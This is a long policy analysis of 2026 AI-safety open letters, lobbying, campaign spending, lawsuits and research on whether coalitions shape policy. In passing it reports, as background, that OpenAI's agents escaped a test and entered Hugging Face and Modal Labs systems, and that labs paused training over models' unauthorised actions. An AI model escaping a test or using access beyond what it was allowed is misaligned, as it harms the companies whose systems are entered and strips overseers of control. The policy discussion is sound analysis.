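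The heads of three leading developers signed the 2023 extinction statement, which asked for no specific action. The staff letter is more specific, but it also asks for nothing that would bind the signers' employers. thezvi thought its careful wording was worth accepting to get so many important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed. He argued that if experts were divided over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might offer.

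A statement accompanying a House bill on monitoring self-improving AI described the bill as a direct response to the letter. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Both companies were reportedly also developing more powerful models.

### Why a company doesn't want to slow down alone

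The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each developer gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

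A penalty greater than 1 for racing would change the outcome. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2. The fewer violations inspectors can detect, the larger the fines have to be, so the letter's request for tools matters to anyone who wants a binding rule. The same reasoning suggests that California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would do little to restrain a developer that expected to earn billions by staying ahead.

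The dilemma is probably less strict in practice. A developer whose agents escape from a test suffers some of the damage through lawsuits and lost trust, so it has some reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A company can evidently stop for a while without an agreement, even if it can't sustain a year-long pause.

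Companies could also agree among themselves, but American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, named this as one difficulty. Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that officials suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

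On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois made a similar request to the companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate it together, and outsiders could verify that they followed it. It would last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they insisted that the framework would not replace legislation.

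Such a framework would begin as a voluntary commitment. If the companies put it into a contract, they could perhaps sue one another for breaking it, but the public could not. The framework would also need the antitrust exemption or at least a promise from officials not to prosecute, and the administration had shown little interest in either.

### The letter for open models

Four days before the staff letter, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), which argues against restricting models whose weights anyone can download. The Trump administration was then debating how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese models of this kind. Microsoft's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

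The letter makes a serious argument that open models improve safety, because they let thousands of outside researchers look for flaws and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. It also warns that if a few closed models run everything, a failure in one could do enormous damage before anyone outside the company noticed. Hugging Face and Modal Labs, whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered, both signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that security restrictions stopped commercial closed models from helping Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company had to use open models that it could run itself.

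The signers also had money at stake. Axios pointed out that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. The signers ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid sweeping restrictions on distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). OpenAI's signature doesn't fit Axios's pattern. But on open models the letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", so a signer could still support narrower limits.

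Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei argued that a developer can't revoke or update a model's weights after releasing them, and the letter concedes this. According to Willison, Anthropic also wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open models. The disagreement is narrower than the publicity suggested, because neither side has ruled out a rule that allows open release unless tests find dangerous abilities. Such a rule would still allow nearly all of today's open models.

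### Two hundred economists

The month's other big letter came from economists. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced on 13 July that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had called for urgent preparation for the effects of much more powerful AI. Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) named signatories from both the left (Paul Krugman) and the right (Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen).

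The statement warns that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses among the risks. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", but it proposes no specific rule for legislators to enact. The signers disagree about taxes, labour law and welfare, and many of them would not have signed a more specific text.

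mtslive, in *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, complained that effects on jobs, welfare and market power are still mostly speculative, and that the signers should have done the research before writing the letter. One of the organisers, Anton Korinek, argued the opposite. Societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity, he said, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

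### The case against binding rules

The main complaint about safety rules is also that they rest on speculation. Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe, and a law written for imagined dangers may require the wrong precautions and miss the real dangers. It would also be hard to repeal. The open-weights letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

Campaigners answer that the summer's incidents were such a demonstration. Public Citizen and about 40 other groups asked for a congressional investigation in *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*. Moshe Vardi, who had signed the 2023 pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line of it, signed the Public Citizen letter too. The incident proves that developers can lose control of a model, but it is far from proof that millions of people might die. Rules can produce the missing evidence,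 though. According to California's lawsuit, state investigators learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Opponents who want proof of harm have a good reason to support mandatory incident reporting, even if the case for a ban remains unproven.

Another complaint is that 50 states could write 50 different laws. In a 2025 submission to the federal government, Amazon warned of a "growing patchwork", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Companies that support regulation share the worry. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that federal law would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed. State rules already differ, and the differences are growing. States set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and only Illinois requires an audit.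 A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Supporters of the state laws can argue that the laws have much in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. A company that meets the shortest reporting deadline has usually met the others too. Campaigners would add a federal minimum standard, but this would answer only part of companies' complaint about differing state rules, because states could still add their own requirements. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). That would give companies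 a single set of rules, but it would also make campaigners depend on Congress, which had not passed a frontier AI law, instead of on states that had.

Competition with China is the objection with the widest political appeal. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, advertised in favour of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Another of its recent ads quoted a manufacturer saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The strongest version of the argument is about safety. If American developers slow down, the most powerful models may come from companies that answer to an authoritarian government and publish their weights, in which case American rules would protect nobody.

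This is a strong argument against a ban that only Americans would obey, but a much weaker one against audits and incident reports, which take some staff time but don't stop a training run. Many campaigners accept that it applies to an actual slowdown and want an agreement with China. Some experts Nolan consulted suggested a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side could verify that the other was complying. No such agreement was close, so supporters of a slowdown have yet to show how one would begin.

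In 2025 Ted Cruz called the moratorium a victory for "Little Tech", small businesses and entrepreneurs, in a statement that CFO Dive published. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups can't. Legislators have mostly dealt with this through revenue thresholds, so the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to the largest developers. Small companies could still suffer indirectly, because many of them build on open models that large companies release. If the law made Meta or Nvidia too cautious to publish weights, those small companies would have to pay for access to closed models. Revenue thresholds don't solve that problem, and campaigners have said less about it.

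Opponents also suspect that the biggest developers want regulation to protect themselves from competition. Campaigners partly share this suspicion, and Anthropic gave them a reason for it in October 2026.

### What Anthropic asked for in private

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds for government action were high (see the discussion of certification). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explained how it would have worked. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by proving its case in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department, but the government would not license them or set standards for their work. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't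 depend on the result.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, said Anthropic's draft had made him "viscerally angry". The draft would also have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The company presumably thought its draft met that standard, but its critics disagreed. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but did not address the complaints about evaluators or about how hard it would be to stop a model.

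About a week later, in late October, the news outlet Punchbowl reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing their Senate bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups had been giving Senate staff feedback on the unpublished text since September. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models.

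The disclosure requirement would have made the bill stricter and the change to the department's power would have made it weaker, so Anthropic was not simply opposing regulation. Its objection fits the leaked draft, in which officials would need a judge's agreement. Wanting a judge involved is reasonable, since the administration had kept Anthropic's models off the market for weeks that summer with little explanation. But Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, helped delay it, and the senators had still not introduced it by early December. Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic may not have been the only obstacle, because the senators also disagreed among themselves.

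Other developers have stated their preferences more openly. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would write risk benchmarks and use them to evaluate new models before general release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The body could be anything from another voluntary scheme to something close to certification, depending on who ran it and whether it could reject a model.

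### The money behind each side

Both sides also spend heavily on elections. Most of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants rapid development and lighter regulation. NOTUS reported that, by the group's own count, it and its affiliated non-profits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. In June 2026, WYSU (2026) cited a count of more than $75 million raised in total, of which the group had spent $23.5 million.

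Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, supports AI safety rules and opposes federal efforts to block state regulation without putting adequate federal safeguards in place. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, half of it from Anthropic, and Amodei had given another $1 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). As a non-profit, it doesn't have to name its donors. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* attributes $30 million of the non-profit's money to undisclosed sources.

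Opponents of regulation say that a few wealthy donors pay for the safety campaign, and these figures largely support that claim. Two of the groups that write the letters, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have also each received large gifts from a single donor. Some personnel overlap too. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the September letter to the Senate, and he also speaks for Public First Action.

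Leading the Future depends just as heavily on a few donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, together about half of the $50.8 million described in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor, and Fortune (2026) reported that he also gave $26 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. While OpenAI was endorsing its employees' call for tools to slow AI development, its president was helping to fund a campaign for lighter rules. His gifts are personal, but members of Congress may not care much about that distinction.

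Concentrated funding is a good reason to check whether campaigners follow their donors' wishes. They didn't in the clearest test available, where Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate to protect state laws and have the government set standards, neither of which Anthropic's draft did. Donors have probably influenced which groups can afford lobbyists and advertising more than what those groups ask for.

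### Alex Bores and the 2026 primaries

Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. A super PAC tied to Public First Action spent $13 million supporting him, and Leading the Future opposed him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

By then, according to Fortune (2026), groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and groups favouring faster development had spent $22 million. Nearly half of the safety groups' spending therefore went to a single race they lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, said the safety groups had wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation.

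The funds' other results look much better. According to figures posted by Representative Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, one lost and two had yet to face voters. Every candidate Public First Action had supported won, except Bores. But both groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, so these records are weak evidence of the money's effect. Up to that point, the two sides had opposed each other only in the New York race, where it is hard to separate AI from everything else voters were considering. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

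The funds' spending may influence the politicians it is never used for or against more than those it is. Fairshake, a fund backed by the cryptocurrency industry, spent $200 million in 2024 and supported candidates of both parties. A legislator who remembers that might avoid sponsoring an AI bill for fear of becoming a target. Public First Action can counter this fear by promising to help legislators who do sponsor one. That promise is less reassuring now that Bores has lost despite $13 million in support.

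### Taking the companies to court

Tired of waiting for Congress, Public Citizen and other non-profits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

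If the court granted such an order, it would bind the companies without any new statute. That is a lot to ask of a judge, who would have to decide which models count as too advanced and whether building them is unfair to consumers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign the extinction statement in 2023 because it required nothing of them, but a plaintiff in a case like this can now quote such warnings as evidence of what the executives knew.

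Six days after the lawsuit, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own. The signers included Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and supporters of faster AI development, and more than 1,000 people had joined them within a week.

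The staff letter that Amodei signed in July contains the obvious defence that if one company stops alone, it merely lets its rivals go ahead. The critics can reply that Anthropic once promised to stop alone if the danger was great enough. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so the statement also reached investors, whom most letters about AI safety don't try to influence. Investors can't make a safety rule, but they can ask a company what it would do if one of its models proved too dangerous to continue training.

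## What does research say about whether letters and coalitions change policy?

At least ten prominent open letters on AI appeared between 13 July and 7 October 2026, from the economists' statement to the progressive groups' warning to candidates. On about three-quarters of the days in that period, a letter had appeared within the previous two weeks. Anything a government did about AI in that period therefore probably came soon after a letter, even if nobody in the government had read the letter.

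Letters also tend to follow events that would have prompted officials to act anyway, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. This confounding makes it hard to isolate a letter's effect on policy.

People also remember successes better than failures. The Future of Life Institute quickly announced that UNESCO had made use of the pause letter, but organisations seldom announce that officials ignored them. Legislators can also give campaigners more credit than they deserve, because thanking them is easy. A list of influential letters compiled from press releases would therefore omit most failures and overstate how much letters influence policy.

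Even a complete list would not show what governments would have done without the letters. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of how American agencies make rules, distinguishes between success, where a group gets the result it wanted, and influence, where the group caused that result. Most of what is known about AI letters concerns success in this sense.

### What would count as evidence of influence

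The best ordinary evidence that a letter changed a bill is a paper trail. If a draft lacks a provision the week before a letter and contains it the week after, and an email between two staff members mentions the letter, coincidence is hard to believe. Copied wording is weaker evidence, because the campaigners may have sent the same wording to the drafters months earlier. The evidence is stronger when the demand was unusual, such as an odd detail that had appeared only in one letter. A requirement for incident reports is weak evidence if it follows a summer of incidents, because the incidents alone could explain it.

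An experiment is better still, because chance decides who gets the message, so news events should affect both groups alike. The political scientist Daniel Bergan ran one during a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails supporting the bill, and those legislators voted for it more often than the others. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which congressional staff took part in simulated health policy lobbying by credible and non-credible coalitions. ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians one at a time, could test the effect of its briefings by choosing at random whom to approach first.

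### Which coalitions get a hearing in Congress

Most bills die in committee because the chair never takes them up. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) examined whether lobbying coalitions affect which bills committee chairs take up. It used data on 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014, collected by MapLight, a non-profit that records which organisations publicly support or oppose bills, partly from the letters they send to members of Congress.

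For each bill, Lorenz counted how many of 430 listed industries and causes were represented among the supporters, then subtracted the number represented among the opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. Lorenz then checked whether a committee had marked up the bill or sent it to the full chamber.

Bills with more diverse support were more likely to receive committee action. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains that larger coalitions tended to do worse than smaller ones when other factors were equal. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side had no detectable association with committee action. Diversity probably matters because committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can pass. When hospitals,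 unions and manufacturers all support a bill, members from many districts will probably hear from somebody they care about.

Lorenz illustrates this with two Republican bills from 2017. The opponents of the health care bill, which failed, were much more diverse than its supporters. The opponents of the tax bill, which passed, outnumbered its supporters but represented fewer kinds of interests.

A letter from 20 AI safety groups might therefore have little more influence than a letter from one. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* should have more, because its backers include unions, churches, consumer groups and actors. By Lorenz's measure, though, adding a hospital association to a coalition of AI groups should help about as much as adding a conservative group. Campaigners have put a lot of effort into uniting left and right, and perhaps too little into recruiting insurers, banks and hospitals,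 which have their own reasons to fear AI failures.

A coalition's diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president, so a diverse coalition may have more influence over the next Congress than it had over the last.

These results have limits. MapLight looks for bills that make progress or make news, and about 21 per cent of the bills in its data cleared a committee, compared with 7 per cent of all bills. The same feature of a bill, such as spending in every state, may also attract both diverse supporters and a sympathetic committee chair. Lorenz controlled for the sponsor's party and committee posts, the number of cosponsors and the number of groups lobbying, but had no good measure of how uncertain people were about a bill's effects. The study also covers organisations'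 positions on existing bills, whereas many AI letters are requests for bills that nobody has written yet.

### Persuading the agencies that write the rules

If Congress passed a law like the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department would still have to write many of the detailed rules. Agencies generally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finishing it, so campaigners would get another chance to influence the result.

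Judge-Lord cites several studies, including Nelson and Yackee's 2012 study of federal rulemaking, as showing that larger coalitions are more successful. Nelson and Yackee suggested that coalitions give officials political information, such as how widely businesses and their experts agree. The finding on larger coalitions seems to conflict with Lorenz's result on size. But large coalitions are often diverse too, so in a study that doesn't separate the two, an apparent effect of size may come from diversity. Agencies and committee chairs may also respond to different things.

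Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 proposed rules between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisations, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Conservative signatures that help a letter persuade a senator may therefore not help it persuade an agency official.

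Letters with thousands of signatures resemble the mass comment campaigns that Judge-Lord studied. Assistants read comments on a random sample of rules, grouped them into 256 coalitions (102 of them single organisations) and scored each coalition from −2, if the final rule went against its demands, to +2, if the rule mostly followed them. The number of comments seemed to matter little. Two environmental coalitions, for example, each scored 1. One had 15 organisations, a 69-page technical submission and about 944,000 supporting comments on a rule about protected waters. The other had three organisations and no mass campaign on a rule about air pollution.

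Across the sample, Judge-Lord found little evidence that public pressure directly made coalitions more successful. Organisations with a mass campaign behind them averaged −0.75, while the average for all organisations was zero. The lower average doesn't mean the campaigns did harm, because groups may go to the public when they already expect to lose.

There was some evidence that public campaigns influenced rules indirectly, through Congress. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members on their side were more successful. But the members sided disproportionately with business coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the pressure campaigns. An AI safety group that mobilises the public around a rule could therefore draw in legislators who support the developers.

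Campaigners can also supply technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. They removed most of the very short comments and the copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. Civil society groups and universities cited more than nine, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Tran and colleagues considered whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information and found little sign of it in the comments. But companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

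The number of sources doesn't measure their quality, and Tran and colleagues measured the evidence people supplied, not its effect. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show that they considered it, because they expect to defend the rule in court. An AI group's submission may therefore appear in a final rule's footnotes without having changed the rule.

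### Wide support and few votes

Campaigners often use polls to argue that a rule would be popular. In the most careful recent study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked at the national or international level. The combinations varied, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

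People chose a proposal with safety as its goal about 56 per cent of the time and one with innovation as its goal about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, by about a quarter of that margin. These preferences did not differ between people who placed themselves on the left and those who placed themselves on the right, which fits the breadth of the coalitions behind the letters.

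Respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The public therefore gives its government the least encouragement to sign a treaty in the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most. The preference for safety in China was also weak enough that it could be due to chance.

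*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 30 September 2026) shows much larger majorities in the United States. Independent safety standards were supported by 86 per cent of respondents and opposed by 9 per cent. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The gap between 86 per cent and Lundgren and Tallberg's 56 probably comes mostly from the questions. Few people object to a safety standard when a pollster asks about it alone, but more hesitate when the question includes an alternative with benefits they also want.

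Campaigners who write mainly about AI escaping human control may be focusing on the less common worry. In the poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm autonomously.

People can also support a rule without being willing to base their vote on it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more AI regulation in October and 12 per cent wanted less. But when the pollsters asked which five issues the president and Congress should concentrate on, 21 per cent included AI, and 61 per cent included inflation and the cost of living.

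A legislator has to consider which voters would change their vote over an issue. Among 1,000 voters divided as in the Quinnipiac poll, 860 would favour independent standards and 90 would oppose them. If one supporter in 100 and one opponent in five would vote on this issue alone, a legislator who backs the standards gains about 9 votes and loses 18. These last two proportions are invented, but gun control shows that the problem is real. In 2013 around nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, and opponents of gun control were known for voting on the issue. A bill to require the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

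Opponents of AI regulation are mostly companies and investors, not a large bloc of voters, so campaign money may matter more here than single-issue voting. Either way, politicians can often ignore the majority without political consequences.

AI may be becoming a higher priority for the public. In Navigator Research's polls, the share who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August and 21 per cent in October, about the same as for crime or taxes. The increase coincided with the summer's incidents, the letters about them and an election campaign, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. If it continues, legislators who tell pollsters they support safety rules may find it harder to neglect those rules in committee.

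### What warnings do to the people who read them

Public letters might work by changing people's minds about the dangers of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how readers see it, and found little or no immediate effect. They also gave one group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action. The group had 97 readers, not counting those excluded for failing a reading test.

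These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising because that is the main fear in many warnings.

The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for campaigners who want mandatory tests. A reader who concludes that AI is dangerous and that tests don't work has no obvious reason to support a testing law, and might prefer a ban or give up on the subject. This result is less certain than the one about society. The researchers asked the same question about the effect on society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about testing, always in the same order, so some of the change may have come from the questions. They also compared readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group.

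A live event also shifted opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human survival. Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

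The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

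Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The talk may have been more convincing to people who hadn't heard the objections, or the experts may have already made up their minds.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. It would be a mistake to expect a similar shift among people who did not attend.

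Both studies measured opinions within minutes of the message. Neither checked whether the effect lasted a week or whether anyone wrote to a legislator. They also didn't test open letters, which are much shorter than an hour's talk or a packet of articles and rely more on who signed them. The MIT interviews with people who signed the pause letter suggest that many hoped for public attention, but nobody has shown that their names change readers' opinions.

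### The nuclear freeze, landmines and genetically modified crops

Earlier campaigns give some idea of how far public pressure can go over a decade or more, which no AI campaign has yet had.

| Campaign | Main demand | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, United States, from 1980 | A mutual and verifiable halt by the United States and the Soviet Union to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | No freeze. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate one class of missiles |
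| Landmine ban, from 1992 | A complete ban on antipersonnel mines | The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which binds about 160 states but not the United States, Russia or China |
| Opposition to genetically modified crops in Europe, from the 1990s | A halt to new approvals, and labels on food | An unofficial halt to approvals until 2004, stricter EU rules on approval and labelling in 2003, and a national right to ban cultivation from 2015 |

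The nuclear freeze campaign was far larger than anything AI campaigners have organised. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures. President Reagan opposed the freeze but won 49 states in 1984, so many people who wanted a freeze evidently voted for him for other reasons. The movement made it politically risky to look uninterested in arms control and may have contributed to the 1987 INF Treaty, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 is an obvious rival explanation.

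Campaigners for an AI slowdown face much the same difficulties. They have wide but shallow public support and an unsympathetic president, and they need an agreement with a rival power that each side could verify. Inspectors could count missiles, but nobody yet has an equally good way to check how a company uses its computers.

The landmine campaign did better partly because friendly governments, led by Canada, were willing to write a treaty without the great powers. It also had a clear demand, visible victims, and a weapon that many officers considered of limited use. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, published an open letter telling President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. They were surprising and highly qualified supporters of a ban, yet the United States did not join the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states,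 which had joined, announced that they would leave because they feared Russia.

About twenty countries have asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, so AI campaigners, like the landmine campaigners, have some governments on their side. But most of these countries have no leading AI developer to regulate. The landmine treaty could work without the great powers because it applied to its members' own armies.

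The campaign against genetically modified crops came closest to what supporters of pre-release approval want. European law had required approval for such crops since 1990, so opponents didn't need a new statute and only had to persuade enough governments to withhold consent. They were also lucky that the mad cow crisis of 1996 had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients because shoppers saw little benefit in them and could easily buy something else.

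American AI campaigners have no approval process to slow down, and many people who want regulation also like the product. Navigator Research found that 62 per cent of frequent AI users wanted more regulation. The summer's incidents are a closer parallel to the mad cow crisis, since they damaged trust in AI companies without campaigners' help. Europe's experience with modified food also shows that a campaign can win a binding rule without being right about the danger, since scientific reviews have generally found approved modified foods to be as safe as other food.

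Three famous campaigns suggest that a letter or a march achieves more when officials already have the power to act and a reason to use it. They can't show how often campaigns succeed, because people forget most of the ones that fail.

### A worked example: the September letter and the November bills

The September letter to the Senate called for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. Nine weeks later, House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which meets all three demands, and a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act, which meets the demands for audits and a federal floor. The timing alone doesn't show whether the letter caused any of this.

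A bill might have met all three of the letter's demands even without the letter. Suppose that each demand had an even chance of appearing in each of the three main frontier AI bills published after the election, independently of the others. Each bill would then have a one-in-eight chance of meeting all three demands, and the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (7/8)³, or 33 per cent.

But audits were much more likely than that. Kalkar and colleagues list independent assessments in both the June and July House proposals and in a pilot programme Connecticut created in May. If audits were certain to appear, each bill would have a one in four chance of meeting all three demands, and the chance of at least one full match would rise to 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent. Drafters copy from one another, so the chances weren't independent, but the calculation shows why a match with such popular demands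 is weak evidence.

Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the letter had shaped the bills, and a 90 per cent chance of a full match if it had. The match is then about 1.6 times (90/58) as likely if the letter mattered as if it didn't, which should raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 28 per cent. Evidence that fits only one explanation would change the estimate much more.

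| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| The letter persuaded the sponsors | Drafts that changed soon after 16 September, with staff messages about the letter | The signers wrote to senators, but the two texts came from the House |
| The signers persuaded them privately | Meetings or memos with the same demands before the letter | Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running ads against preemption in Trahan's state in June |
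| The summer's incidents alarmed them | Provisions that answer the incidents but go beyond the letter | The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when models take unintended actions against others |
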